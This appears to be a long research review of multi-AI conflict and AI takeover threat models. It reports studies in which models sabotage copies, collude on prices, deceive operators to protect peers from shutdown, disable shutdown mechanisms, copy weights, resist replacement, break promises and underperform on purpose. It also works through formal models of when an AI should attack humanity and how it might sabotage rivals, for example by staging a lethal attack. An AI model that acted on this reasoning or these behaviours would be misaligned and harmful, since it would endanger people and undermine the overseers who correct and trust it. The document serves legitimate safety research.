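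The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. Anthropic found that its Mythos models often locked the other copies out before settling the conflict productively. In some episodes with both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one copy won by force and then gave up its victory for a truce. That is a good outcome for a software project, but in a contest for lasting power, the other copies would have to rely on the winner to give back its advantage.

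The experiment shows that copies with identical weights can still fight when their instructions conflict. It is less clear what would have happened if the copies had known about one another from the start. Some of the fighting came from a mistake about motives, and it often stopped once the copies corrected that mistake. Anthropic blames the worst behaviour, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, on repeatedly failing to consider others' goals. It also warns that more capable models don't necessarily coordinate better and can use force sooner.

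### Can copies with the same goal work as a team?

Copies with the same goal can still get in each other's way. Anthropic asked groups of between 10 and 80 copies to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, and all the games were bad. In the groups of 80, copies of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them, because the changes often conflicted and the copies then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this mainly because each copy kept to its own files and hardly collaborated. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and completed most of its changes.

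Copies did better when the work was easy to divide. Anthropic had 45 copies of Mythos Preview search 15 open-source projects for security flaws and coordinate through a shared forum. They found 266 flaws, while copies that searched assigned areas independently found 21. This comparison overstates the benefit of coordination, because the coordinating group used about four times as much computation and found roughly half its flaws outside the areas assigned to the independent copies. Within those areas, the two methods used about the same amount of computation per flaw. However, the coordinating copies learned to specialize and built their own tools, which Anthropic expects to give such groups an advantage in future.

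A third experiment tested whether copies could pool what they knew. Groups of four had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual copies showed which was right. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models were right 17% to 36% of the time, worse than chance. A single copy with all the facts was right nearly every time.

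This last result is relevant to the two bridge builders. Some takeoff models treat a thousand copies with one goal as one very large agent. That assumption needs evidence of its own if four copies can talk freely and still fail to combine a handful of facts. Mythos 5's score suggests that the problem may shrink as AI models improve.

### Making the same choice at the same moment

Copies that face the same situation tend to do the same thing, even when they have many options. In an early version of the game experiment, Anthropic started 30 copies at once, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several copies in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When the researchers asked a group to make something impressive, more than half the copies chose either a program that draws realistic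 light or a compiler that can compile itself. Copies with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have shared what they learned.

The similarity between copies of an AI is harmful when they need to do different things. Anthropic had copies manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they all set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

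Being copies of one AI does not guarantee cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Players who always make the same choice can only reach mutual cooperation or mutual defection. When Anthropic had copies play the game repeatedly, with a way to communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which ruined their scores. Copies that could read each other's code might have a way to secure mutual cooperation.

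In another game the copies did cooperate, at their customers' expense. Three to eight copies sold goods bought at the same wholesale price, each with instructions to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the copies still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. It seems that copies with opposed instructions don't necessarily compete if they can all see that competing would cost them money.

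*Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) examines the disadvantage of being alike in the minority game, where an odd number of players each choose one of two options and those who choose the less popular option win. With 11 players who decide by tossing coins, each wins about 38% of the time. If six of them are instead copies that apply the same rule to the same information, those six always lose, because they all choose the same option and so make it the more popular one.

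The paper's pilot study had roughly this result. It mixed a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a weaker one, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, in groups of 11. A single copy of the stronger model had a small and unreliable advantage, which disappeared with two or three copies. Six copies did worse than the five weaker players. The result is tentative because the study used one pair of models, one prompt and at most three runs of each arrangement. The paper attributes the copies' loss to their being the same model, not to their greater strength, but the study has not yet tested this with a group of identical players of middling strength.

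In principle, two copies that can communicate can choose a leader at random. Each tosses a coin ten times, reads the results as a binary number and sends it to the other, and the copy with the higher number leads. They tie, on average, once in 1,024 attempts. This works only if each copy has its own source of randomness and acts on the result. In the *Crowded at the Frontier* pilot, giving the players private randomness did not restore the stronger model's advantage. According to the paper's mathematics, randomness avoids the loss only if copies use more of it as their number grows.

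Similarity between copies could help or hurt a takeover attempt. Copies that cannot communicate might still choose the same moment to act if they had the same information and reasoned in the same way. But they would also share mistakes, so if one copy overestimated its chances, many others would probably do so at the same time. Anthropic expects agents to behave less uniformly outside the laboratory, where they have different histories and run on different companies' models.

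### Protecting other models from shutdown

In the turf war, the copies' tasks gave them a reason to harm one another. A team led by Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, tested how models behave when their task requires them to let another AI be shut down (Kahn, 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). The team tested seven leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and three Chinese companies.

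Each model played a "critic" at a fictional AI company. It had to assess another AI agent, called the peer, or manage files that included the peer's weights. If the critic did its job honestly, the peer would be shut down. Nobody asked the critic to prevent this or mentioned the possibility. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a later replication, sets out the original design in more detail. There were six scenarios, which tested whether the critic would:

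- inflate a grade, or fake a passing score, to save a failing peer (two scenarios);
- change a setting so that a low score no longer led to shutdown;
- behave honestly only when it thought people were watching;
- move the peer's weights to another server before someone deleted them or retired the old server (two scenarios).

The critic also received a record of how well it had worked with the peer before. The record appeared in a company file, in both the file and the critic's instructions, or in a summary in the critic's memory. It gave a trust score out of 10, which was 9.5 for a good peer, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for a bad one.

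All seven models protected peers to some degree. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a good peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights to another server in up to 97%. Most models acted covertly, but Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused tasks that would get the peer shut down and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. Models protected trusted peers most, but gave even bad ones some protection. Having a peer also changed how some models treated themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials on average with a peer and 1% without one.

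The prompts might have pushed the models towards this. Kahn reports that Google DeepMind researchers had traced much of the earlier evidence of AI self-preservation to prompts that stressed how important it was to achieve a goal, and that the behaviour almost vanished without such language. Song told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. She also said the team did not know why the models acted as they did. They might have been playing a role, repeating patterns from their training data or stretching a rule against causing harm, or they might have had some real motive to preserve others.

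The replication supports the general finding but not every number. It tested five of the models, with 50 trials for each combination of model, scenario and type of peer. In most scenarios, models again protected a peer more often when they had a better relationship with it. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, perhaps because Google had changed the model. The 99.7% figure is therefore best read as a result for one model at one time.

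The replication also tested whether critics protect only other AIs, a question Song's team had left open. It replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and kept everything else the same. Across four models, the critics protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. This suggests something closer to reluctance to harm a colleague than loyalty to AIs as a group, although a model that deceives its operators to spare a colleague is still misaligned.

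Neither account describes the peer as a copy of the critic, so the experiments don't show whether a model would favour its own copies over other AIs. They do show that a model may protect another agent without being told to, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every AI treats every other as a threat. But the peers were not competing with the critic for anything, and a model might not protect a peer that was.

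### Would AIs with lasting goals behave the same way?

The models in these experiments mostly got their goals from a prompt and pursued them for a few hours. The theory of AI takeover concerns AIs with their own goals, which last for months or years. This mismatch affects each result differently.

The copies in the turf war gave up little by agreeing to truces. A copy that gave up on its programming language lost nothing it would care about the next day, when it would no longer exist. An AI that wanted permanent control of the world's resources would lose nearly everything by conceding, so Mythos 5's 98% is probably too optimistic a guide to rivalry between AIs with incompatible lasting goals. But copies with lasting goals might be less likely to have incompatible ones. The three copies fought because people had given them conflicting orders. If they had all shared a deeper goal, and had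 known it, they could have ignored the orders and worked together, which would be more dangerous to people than the turf war.

AI agents have also shown something like this willingness to put the group first outside a planned experiment. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, running on more than one model, cooperated without permission in a July 2026 incident that included an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and that some did so even though it harmed their own tasks. Sacrifice for a group evidently does not require the long selection that Shulman described, or identical weights. Nor does it require a lasting goal, because agents with similar short-term aims can have enough reason to help one another.

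Developers therefore can't infer how a group will behave from tests of one copy. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson uses the Hugging Face incident and others to argue that safety properties of individual agents often don't carry over to groups. Tests of one copy also miss rivalry, since a copy with no one to compete against would have shown no sign of the sabotage that Anthropic saw.

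None of these experiments set an old version against its successor, where titotal's argument predicts the worst conflict. A direct test would tell a model that its replacement will have a slightly different goal, and vary the size of the difference. If the model resisted only large changes, that would support Hubinger's view. If it resisted even small ones, a developer that released a new version every seven weeks would give its existing models a new rival each time, and each model would have only a few weeks to act.

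## When should an AI with rivals strike, if ever?

An AI with rivals has to weigh the strength it gains by waiting against the arrival of new competitors. titotal built a simple model of this trade-off. As in the argument about conflict between versions, the model assumes that every AI is a maximizer with its own goal, and therefore an enemy of humanity and of every other AI.

### titotal's timing model

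In the model, an AI has to win twice. It must beat humanity, and it must then win a war against the other AIs. P(t) is its chance of beating humanity if it attacks after *t* years. titotal gives all the AIs an equal chance in the war that follows, so

chance of final success = P(t) / N(t)

N(t) is the number of AIs in the war, including the one deciding, and titotal adjusts it for strength. Ten rivals with a tenth of the AI's strength each would count as one, making N 2, while ten rivals each twice as strong as the AI would make N 21. N grows more slowly than the population of AIs if early AIs can use their head start to hold newcomers back, and faster if newcomers have fewer bugs and more resources.

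Suppose P grows by a factor *a* each year and N by a factor *b*. The chance of final success then changes by a factor of *a*/*b*, so waiting helps only if *a* is greater than *b*. More generally, the AI gains by waiting as long as

P′/P > N′/N

where P′ and N′ are the rates at which P and N are growing. In other words, P must grow proportionally faster than N.

The numbers below are an illustration, not a forecast. P starts at 1% and doubles every year until it reaches 100%, while N starts at 1 and grows by 50% every year.

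| Years of waiting | P | N | Chance of final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 4% | 2.3 | 1.8% |
| 4 | 16% | 5.1 | 3.2% |
| 6.6 | 100% | 14.8 | 6.8% |
| 8 | 100% | 25.6 | 3.9% |

The AI should strike after 6.6 years, as soon as P stops growing, because further delay only adds rivals. Rivals can also make a quicker plan better, even if it is less likely to beat humanity. For example, if a plan never has more than a 50% chance against humanity but is ready in 3.3 years, N is only 3.8 by then and the chance of final success is about 13%.

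If the growth rates are reversed, so that P grows by half each year and N doubles, the chance of success falls by a quarter every year, from 1% at the start to 0.24% after five years. The best time to strike is then immediately, and this would also be true if P started at 10% or 0.001%.

In reality, P would probably level off gradually, which makes the best time to strike earlier. Suppose the *odds* of beating humanity double each year, so that P rises more slowly as it approaches 100%. If N again grows by half, the AI should strike after about 6.1 years, when its chance of beating humanity is only 41%. A lone AI would have no such reason to attack before it was nearly sure of winning.

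The rule applies only to the present moment, so an AI that looked just one year ahead could wrongly choose to attack immediately. Suppose P doubles each year and N grows by five a year, with one new contender from each of five developers. In the first year, N goes from 1 to 6 and the chance of success falls to 0.33%. After that, P keeps doubling while five more rivals make less and less difference, so the chance of success rises to 2.9% by the time P reaches 100%. This AI should wait, even though waiting lowers its chance of success at first.

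### Five patterns of behaviour

titotal draws five patterns from the model. In one, an AI that improves quickly tolerates a few more enemies, waits until its chance against humanity stops rising, and then strikes. The surviving AIs fight one another afterwards.

In what titotal calls the kamikaze scenario, an AI that can't keep up with newer AIs attacks immediately, however poor its chances. The AIs least able to improve themselves would therefore be the most likely to attack early. If most AIs were in this position, they would attack and fail one after another, which would warn people of the danger.

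An AI could also try to slow the arrival of rivals. It might spread viruses that sabotage AI companies, harm promising developers in staged accidents, or write security software that keeps new AIs from escaping. titotal thinks the most obvious method is to make people afraid of AI, perhaps by getting a competitor to carry out an attack that kills hundreds or thousands of people before it fails.

The benefit of sabotage depends on how soon it works. Suppose P grows by half each year and N doubles. After three years, the AI cuts the growth of N to 20% a year but halves its own P. If it then waits until P reaches 100%, about 13 years from the start, its chance of final success is 2%, twice what it would get from an immediate attack. If the slowdown takes six years to arrange, there are already too many rivals. Even if the sabotage doesn't reduce P, the AI's chance after waiting until P reaches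 100% is only 0.6%.

A fourth possibility is that several AIs form a coalition, pooling their knowledge so that P grows faster for all of them and destroying any AI that refuses to join. If P grew faster than N, they would wait, defeat humanity together and fight over the result. titotal considers this probably the worst outcome for people but doubts that such an alliance would last. Every member plans to eliminate the others eventually and may gain by betraying them first. A slow-growing member has reason to attack a faster one before the gap widens. Some goals would also clash before humanity was defeated. For example, an AI that wants to keep people permanently happy on morphine can't let its partner exterminate them.

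The fifth pattern is all against the leader. A weapon that defeated humanity might also destroy every rival AI, so the first AI to use it would win everything. As soon as one AI came close to having such a weapon, all the others would have an urgent reason to help people stop it, and then to do the same to the next leader. Extra AIs would then matter because they lowered P by fighting on humanity's side, not because they divided the prize.

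titotal expects some mixture of these patterns, because AIs will differ in their goals, growth rates and judgement. titotal also thinks that N will probably grow much faster than P, since taking over the world is very hard and early AIs will make many mistakes. By the model's logic, that would make hopeless early attacks common. But this conclusion holds only if the AI has nothing better to do than attack.

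### The option of never striking

The model finds the best date for an attack but doesn't determine whether the AI should attack at all. Suppose an AI values peaceful compliance at 5% of a complete victory, perhaps because people would let it keep running or promote some of its aims. Suppose also that a failed attack is worth nothing to it. Then it should strike only if its chance of final success is above 5%. If its chance is 1% and falling, it should never strike. If its chance will peak at 6.8%, it should plan to attack, but it would give up the plan if compliance became worth 7%.

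The chance of success is only part of the comparison. Carlsmith compares an AI's best "rogue" option, meaning its best way of seeking power without permission, with the best option that isn't rogue. He considers how satisfied the AI would be with the peaceful option, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, and how much it fears failure. One simple way to put these together is to say that attacking is better only if

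*S* × (1 − *i*) − (1 − *S*) × *f* > *c*

Here *S* is the chance of final success, and a complete victory is worth 1. The value of complying is *c*, the AI's dislike of what it must do to win is *i*, and its loss from a failed attempt is *f*. If *c* is 0.05, *i* is 0.2 and *f* is 0.05, the AI needs about a 12% chance of success before it should attack. Without this modest aversion to violence and failure, the threshold would be 5%.

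Carlsmith points out that an AI with overwhelming power can ignore most of these considerations. It hardly needs to think about failure, and it has so many ways to win that it can probably find one it doesn't mind. An AI with strong rivals is more likely to fail and has fewer ways to win, so its fear of failure and its objections to certain methods could decide whether it strikes.

Whether an AI should strike depends partly on how much it would gain from complying peacefully. One commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* notes that people already live among others who don't fully share their values, and that violent takeovers would be much more common if that alone were reason enough for one. The comparison is useful, but AIs that could double their strength every year, as people can't, might find peace less attractive. A reader of *Can the AI afford to wait*, a forum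 post about early attacks, argues more narrowly that an AI weaker than the rest of the world combined would probably consider other ways to reach its goals before trying a risky takeover.

An AI could also let another AI take the risk of attacking humanity. In titotal's model, the AI that defeats humanity has no advantage in the war that follows. When N is 14.8 and P is 100%, an AI that attacks has a 6.8% chance of final success. If it does nothing, and there is a 90% chance that some other AI defeats humanity, it still has a 6.1% chance. Attacking adds less than one percentage point. This argument for waiting doesn't apply to an AI whose rivals would gain a lasting advantage by going first, as in the fifth pattern.

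### How the risk of shutdown changes the choice

Compliance is worth less to an AI that expects people to shut it down. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out the effect for a single AI. The AI earns one unit of reward in each period that it runs. If it complies, people shut it down with probability *p* in each period. If it seizes control, it pays a one-off cost *C* and nobody can ever shut it down. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, measures its patience: a unit of reward in the next period is worth γ units now. The two options are then worth

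complying: 1 / (1 − γ(1 − *p*))

seizing control: γ / (1 − γ) − *C*

With γ at 0.99 and *p* at 1%, complying is worth 50.25 and seizing control is worth 99 minus whatever the AI loses by doing it. The AI should therefore seize control if it would lose less than 48.75 units. A less patient AI, with γ at 0.9, should do so only if it would lose less than about 3.7 units, even if *p* were 10%.

Nothing in this model changes over time, so the AI should act either immediately or never. Saklakov acknowledges that this result would not hold if waiting made success more likely or reduced what the AI would lose in achieving it, as it does in titotal's model.

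Saklakov also assumes that an attack always succeeds. If it succeeds only with probability *S*, costs nothing and leaves the AI with nothing when it fails, then attacking is worth 99 × *S* to an AI with γ at 0.99. The chance it needs depends heavily on the risk of shutdown:

| Risk of shutdown in each period | Value of complying | Chance of success needed to justify an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | no chance is high enough |
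| 1% | 50.3 | 51% |
| 10% | 9.2 | 9.3% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0% |

An AI with about a 1% chance of winning has reason to attack only if it is almost certain that people are about to shut it down. titotal assumes the kamikaze AI is in this position, expecting its enemies to destroy it if it waits.

The risk of shutdown also depends on what people expect. Saklakov concludes that if an AI has nothing to lose by attacking, and both sides know it, people should shut it down first. But if the AI expects this, it sees a higher *p* and needs a smaller chance of success to justify an attack, which gives people more reason to shut it down.

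### Rivals with the same goal, and AIs that want less than everything

titotal's formula counts every other AI as an enemy. Suppose instead that some of them share the AI's goal, and that the goal is impersonal. If *m* of the N contenders have this goal, including the AI itself, then

chance that the goal wins = P × *m* / N

This can reverse the model's conclusion. Suppose again that P grows by half each year and N doubles, but that half of all new AIs share the first one's goal. After a year, P is 1.5%, N is 2 and *m* is 1.5 on average, so the goal's chance has risen from 1% to 1.1%. When P reaches 100% after about 11 years, the goal's chance is 50%. Growth rates that seemed to require an immediate attack now favour waiting. If only one in ten new AIs shares the goal, its chance falls to 0.8% in the first year but eventually reaches 10%.

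An AI with an indexical goal gets no such benefit, because its *m* is always 1. For other AIs, much depends on whether goals carry over from one model to the next, as Hubinger expects. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* is more doubtful that they would carry over between "schemers", AIs that hide their real goals while they seek power. If many different goals are consistent with good performance in training, two schemers are unlikely to end up with the same one. Developers could also change the training data between models to make a match less likely. One reader replied to the paper's related claim that a schemer would struggle to pass its goals to its successor, pointing out that the first AI's existence proves that machine learning can produce an agent like it. That shows only that a match is possible, so an AI would still have to guess how many newcomers share its goals.

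titotal also assumes that an AI will never be satisfied with less than everything. Redwood Research describes several AIs that might be. One might care mainly about its own well-being, or about a near-term cause such as animal welfare. Another might want paperclips but not care much whether it gets a billion or a trillion. Suppose an AI could get 90% of what it wants from a single data centre and a promise that it could keep running. It should not attack unless its chance of success is above 90%, no matter how many rivals are on the way.

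People could raise the value of compliance by paying an AI to cooperate, but only if the AI believes they will keep their word. An offer worth 20% of a complete victory is worth only 5% to an AI that sees a one-in-four chance of being paid. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* gives several reasons an AI might doubt the offer. The AI's developer can train false beliefs into it, the law doesn't let it own property, and whoever is in charge later may refuse to pay. The post suggests payments that people can make quickly and can't easily take back.

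How much people would have to offer the AI also depends on what it could get without a deal, so they would have to offer more if it had a better chance of takeover. In a fast takeoff, models might go quickly from ones that people can control without offering them anything to ones that want more than people can offer. A slow takeoff would leave more time to make a deal, but also more time for rivals to appear.

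### AIs that expect to be replaced

An AI may have reason to act early even if it has no rivals yet. *Can the AI afford to wait* mentions that the AI's developer could retrain it, or abandon it because a better model came along or the company's leadership changed. The post suggests that an AI would weigh the "goal decay" from retraining against the improvement in its chance of success. It might accept a small change in its goals, but many small changes could add up to one it would never have accepted at the start.

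Adding goal decay to titotal's model makes waiting less attractive. In the first illustration, the chance of final success rises by a third every year. Suppose the AI also loses a fixed share of the value of a future victory each year, through changed goals or the risk of abandonment. Waiting is then better than striking now only if the loss is below 25% a year. At 20%, the 6.8% chance after 6.6 years is worth the same to the AI as a 1.5% chance now, which is barely better than striking at once.

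The post suggests that the weakest AI capable of a takeover may be well below human level at many tasks, and may be unable to stop training from changing its goals. If so, the first attempt could come earlier than people expect and be poorly prepared. Readers disagreed about whether such an AI would judge the timing well. One expected some AIs to attack too early and others to wait too long. Another thought that any AI with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would reason quite well.

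Redwood Research predicts less dramatic behavior from AIs that expect to be overtaken. It defines an early misaligned AI as one with no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. In its fictional example, a model called CoCo-Q wants power but never attempts a takeover, because no opportunity is worth the risk of getting caught. Instead, it quietly sabotages research that might expose it or change its goals. Nine months later, its developer deploys a stronger misaligned model, which leads to an AI takeover.

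CoCo-Q and titotal's kamikaze AI have similar chances but behave differently, because CoCo-Q has something to gain by staying hidden. Sabotage is less risky than an attack, and it could help a later AI that shares some of CoCo-Q's aims or might reward it. If CoCo-Q expected nothing from its successors, its best option could be a deal with people. Redwood Research proposes offering one in which the AI reveals its misalignment and stops its sabotage, and people fund a foundation to promote its interests.

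In *Testing for scheming with model deletion*, Guive proposes an experiment in which developers tell a model that they are about to delete its weights, and do so unless it escapes or admits to scheming in return for a reward. A schemer could no longer wait for a better moment, but it might still accept deletion for the reason Bostrom gave, that people would then trust its successors more. Guive thinks this is more likely if the model's goal is not indexical, if it is patient and willing to take risks, and if it can predict the goals of later models. One commenter objected that an escape would probably fail, so a large and believable reward would be more effective than the threat.

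An AI with rivals can act early without attacking. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) imagines a misaligned AI, Agent-4, whose developer is only a month ahead of two competitors. Agent-4 expects its developer to discover its misalignment and shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights and joins forces with a Chinese AI, Deep-1, in something like a corporate merger. Later it leaks its weights around the world so that other governments will run it. Agent-4 considers both a takeover and a deal with people, and chooses steps that would help with either. The scenario is informed guesswork, but Agent-4's strategy is more plausible than an immediate attack if the AI can find hosts and allies.

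Real models have also occasionally resisted replacement in tests. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave OpenAI's o1 a strong goal and let it find messages saying it would soon be replaced. In about 2% of trials, o1 tried to copy itself and interfere with its replacement.

*SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a more recent and much broader study, tested 15 models in 142 scenarios in which a simulated person leaves a model to carry out a decision about itself, such as accepting shutdown or handing its work to a replacement. The study counted as resistance any attempt to prevent, delay or reverse the change, as well as milder hesitation or protest. Models resisted in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, with rates from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The resistance was usually quiet. In 35% of these cases, the model promised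 to take the required step and never did.

Some models also performed badly on purpose to avoid replacement. Models deliberately gave wrong answers on a short knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would get the model replaced and its weights deleted, compared with 5% when the score had no such consequence.

The size of the loss mattered too. When models faced permanent deletion in one set of scenarios, they resisted and the person's intended outcome didn't happen in 24% of episodes. The rate fell to 12% when they faced only a restricted mode that preserved their data and settings. This fits the idea that an AI is less likely to resist if it loses less by complying, and it gives developers a reason to store old weights instead of deleting them. But the effect varied widely between models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed. Not all the resistance was about self-preservation, either.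 In one comparison, models obstructed a cost cut in 64% of episodes when it would remove an ordinary tool, and in 51% when it would remove the model itself.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for bias more directly by asking a model about the same upgrade twice, once as the system already in use and once as its proposed replacement. The performance figures are identical in both cases, so a model shows self-preservation bias if it rejects the upgrade in the first role but recommends it in the second. Zhang and colleagues report that this bias was strongest when the successor was only slightly better. If that pattern carried over to AIs capable of a takeover, frequent small upgrades might provoke more resistance than occasional large ones.

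## How long a lead does the first AI need, and what if it does not know it is first?

titotal's timing model treats rivals as competitors for a prize that one AI wins by defeating humanity. It leaves out an earlier contest, in which the first AI tries to disable the second before the second can protect itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein study this contest in their Lag-Attack-Defence model. They want to know how likely one AI is to end up alone, and what would make that less likely, because they think a world with several AIs would be safer for people. The AIs in the model are hypothetical agents that plan strategically, seek power and improve themselves whenever they can.

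### A race between attack and defence

The model has four lengths of time:

- Takeoff time runs from the moment an AI exists until it is pursuing its goals autonomously and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
- Lag time is the gap between the start of the first AI's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- Attack time is how long an AI needs after its takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
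- Defence time is how long it needs after its takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

An attack is anything that permanently disempowers a rival that has not completed a defence. In the simplest version there are only two AIs, and each knows which of them is first. The first attacks as soon as it can, and the second defends as soon as it can. If takeoff takes equally long for both, it drops out of the comparison, and the first AI wins when

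attack time < lag time + defence time

Suppose the attack time is 30 days, the defence time is 20 and the lag is 15. Counting from the end of the first AI's takeoff, the attack comes on day 30, before the second AI would be safe on day 35, so the first AI wins. If the lag is only 5 days, the second AI is safe from day 25 and the attack fails.

The first AI therefore needs a lead equal to its attack time minus its rival's defence time, or 10 days in this example. If attacking is quicker than defending, any lead will do. Faster AIs also need shorter leads. If both AIs worked three times as fast, an attack would take 10 days and a defence just under 7, so the 5-day lead that was too short before would be enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest limiting AIs' access to resources, which would slow them down and so lengthen the lead needed. In their example, an attack takes 100 days, a defence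 takes 50 and the second AI is 51 days behind, so the first AI wins by a day. If scarcity makes both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days and the second AI is safe after 126.

Nobody knows these times in advance, so it makes more sense to ask for a probability. Suppose the three times are independent and normally distributed, with the same averages as before (30, 20 and 15 days) and standard deviations of 10 days for attack, 10 for defence and 5 for lag. The first AI's margin of victory is defence time plus lag time minus attack time. On average this is 5 days, with a standard deviation of √(10² + 10² + 5²) = 15 days. The margin is positive, and the first AI wins, about 63% of the time. Changing only the average lead gives:

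| Average lead | Chance that the first AI wins |
|---|---|
| 5 days | 37% |
| 10 days | 50% |
| 15 days | 63% |
| 30 days | 91% |
| 45 days | 99% |

With no lead, the chance is 24%. The first AI could end up with no lead if someone stole its weights, although Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the thief would also need the skill to use and improve the model.

We can't tell from the leads between today's public models whether a real first AI would win, because no one knows how long an attack would take. The strongest open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed one in December 2026. If an attack takes a month, a rival that far behind has not finished its takeoff when the attack comes. But if an attack takes a year and a defence takes six months, the first AI needs a lead of about six months, so 93 days is too short.

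Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally, from research on cybersecurity, that attack will be quicker than defence. A defender has to find and fix every flaw the attacker finds. Suppose a system has ten flaws and both sides search for them at random. If each side finds one, the defender is safe only if both found the same one, which has a 1 in 10 chance. If each finds five, the chance that they found the same five is 1 in 252. But if each finds all ten, the defender is certainly safe. More effort on both sides can therefore help the attacker at first and the defender in the end.

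Developers can help by finding and fixing flaws before an AI has to defend itself, which would shorten the time it needs for defence. Anthropic's partners did something similar with Claude Mythos Preview. The same work would also make it harder for a misaligned AI to attack people.

### When an attack is worth the risk

An AI that could win might still choose not to attack. In the next version of the model, each AI weighs the possible outcomes by how likely they are and how much it values them. If *p* is the chance of victory, the first AI attacks when

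*p* × (value of victory) + (1 − *p*) × (value of a failed attack) > value of not attacking

The chance *p* includes the possibility that the second AI doesn't bother to defend itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect victory to be worth far more to the AI than not attacking, and a failed attack to be worth somewhat less.

Whether the AI should attack depends heavily on how bad failure would be. Let victory be worth 1 and not attacking 0.5. If a failed attack is worth 0.4, the AI should attack whenever its chance of winning is above 17%. That threshold rises to 50% if failure is worth 0, and to 75% if failure is worth −1. An AI with a 63% chance would therefore attack in the first two cases but not in the third. If failing were no worse than never trying, any chance of winning would be enough. A failed attack might end the AI's trade with others or provoke retaliation, and Kirk-Giannini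 and Goldstein think the harm to the AI would probably rise with the number of AIs that could impose sanctions.

The second AI's choice is easier. If it defends itself successfully, it ends up about as well off as if no attack had come, and if it fails, it is no worse off than if it hadn't tried. If it thinks there is a 50% chance of an attack, and its defence would hold 37% of the time, defending raises its chance of survival from 50% to about 68%. It should defend unless doing so would take a lot away from its other projects.

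So far the first AI can only attack or do something else, and the second can only defend or do something else. Letting each choose freely changes little, according to Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein. If the second AI attacks and the first defends, the attack works only if

lag time + attack time < defence time

With the average times above, this is impossible, because it would require 45 days to be less than 20. With the normally distributed times, it happens in about 5% of cases. Preparing an attack also leaves the second AI undefended if the first one strikes. The paper therefore predicts that the leader will attack and the laggard will defend.

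Their argument that the leader won't defend is weaker. They say that a failed attack, the worst result of attacking, is about as good for the leader as the best result of defending, because either way it faces a long-term enemy. But they also say that a failed attack could bring sanctions and retaliation. If those are severe, a leader that doubts its attack would succeed has a good reason to defend.

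### An AI that does not know whether it is first

All of this assumes that each AI knows its position. A real AI might not, since developers sometimes keep their strongest models secret. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein represent this uncertainty by allowing the lag to be negative. For example, an AI might know that it and its rival are six months apart but think it equally likely to be ahead or behind.

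Attacking is less attractive to an AI that does not know whether it is first. Because it may be behind, it has a lower chance of winning and more reason to fear that its rival will strike while it prepares its own attack. Being caught without a defence is the worst outcome in the model, so the AI has more reason to build one.

An example shows how strong this effect is. Let victory be worth 1 to the AI, its own destruction 0, and any outcome in which it survives alongside its rival *c*. The rival knows its own position, and will attack if it is ahead and defend if it is behind. With the normally distributed times, the AI's attack succeeds 63% of the time if it is ahead, and its defence holds 37% of the time if it is behind. If *q* is the probability it gives to being ahead, then

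attacking is worth *q* × (0.63 + 0.37*c*)

defending is worth *q* × *c* + (1 − *q*) × 0.37*c*

The AI should attack when it is more than 28% confident of being ahead if *c* is 0.4, but only when it is more than 70% confident if *c* is 0.8. An AI with no idea whether it leads would put *q* at 50%, so it would attack in the first case and defend in the second. Uncertainty about its position pushes the AI towards defence in both cases, but prevents an attack only when the AI would be fairly content to share the world.

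The rival may be just as uncertain. One reader of the draft suggested looking for the game's Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose both AIs put their chance of being ahead at 50%, and *c* is 0.8 for both. If the rival attacks, defending is worth 0.53 and attacking 0.50, so the AI should defend. If the rival defends, attacking is worth 0.87 and defending 0.80, so the AI should attack. Mutual defence is therefore unstable, because each AI could attack without risking an attack in return.

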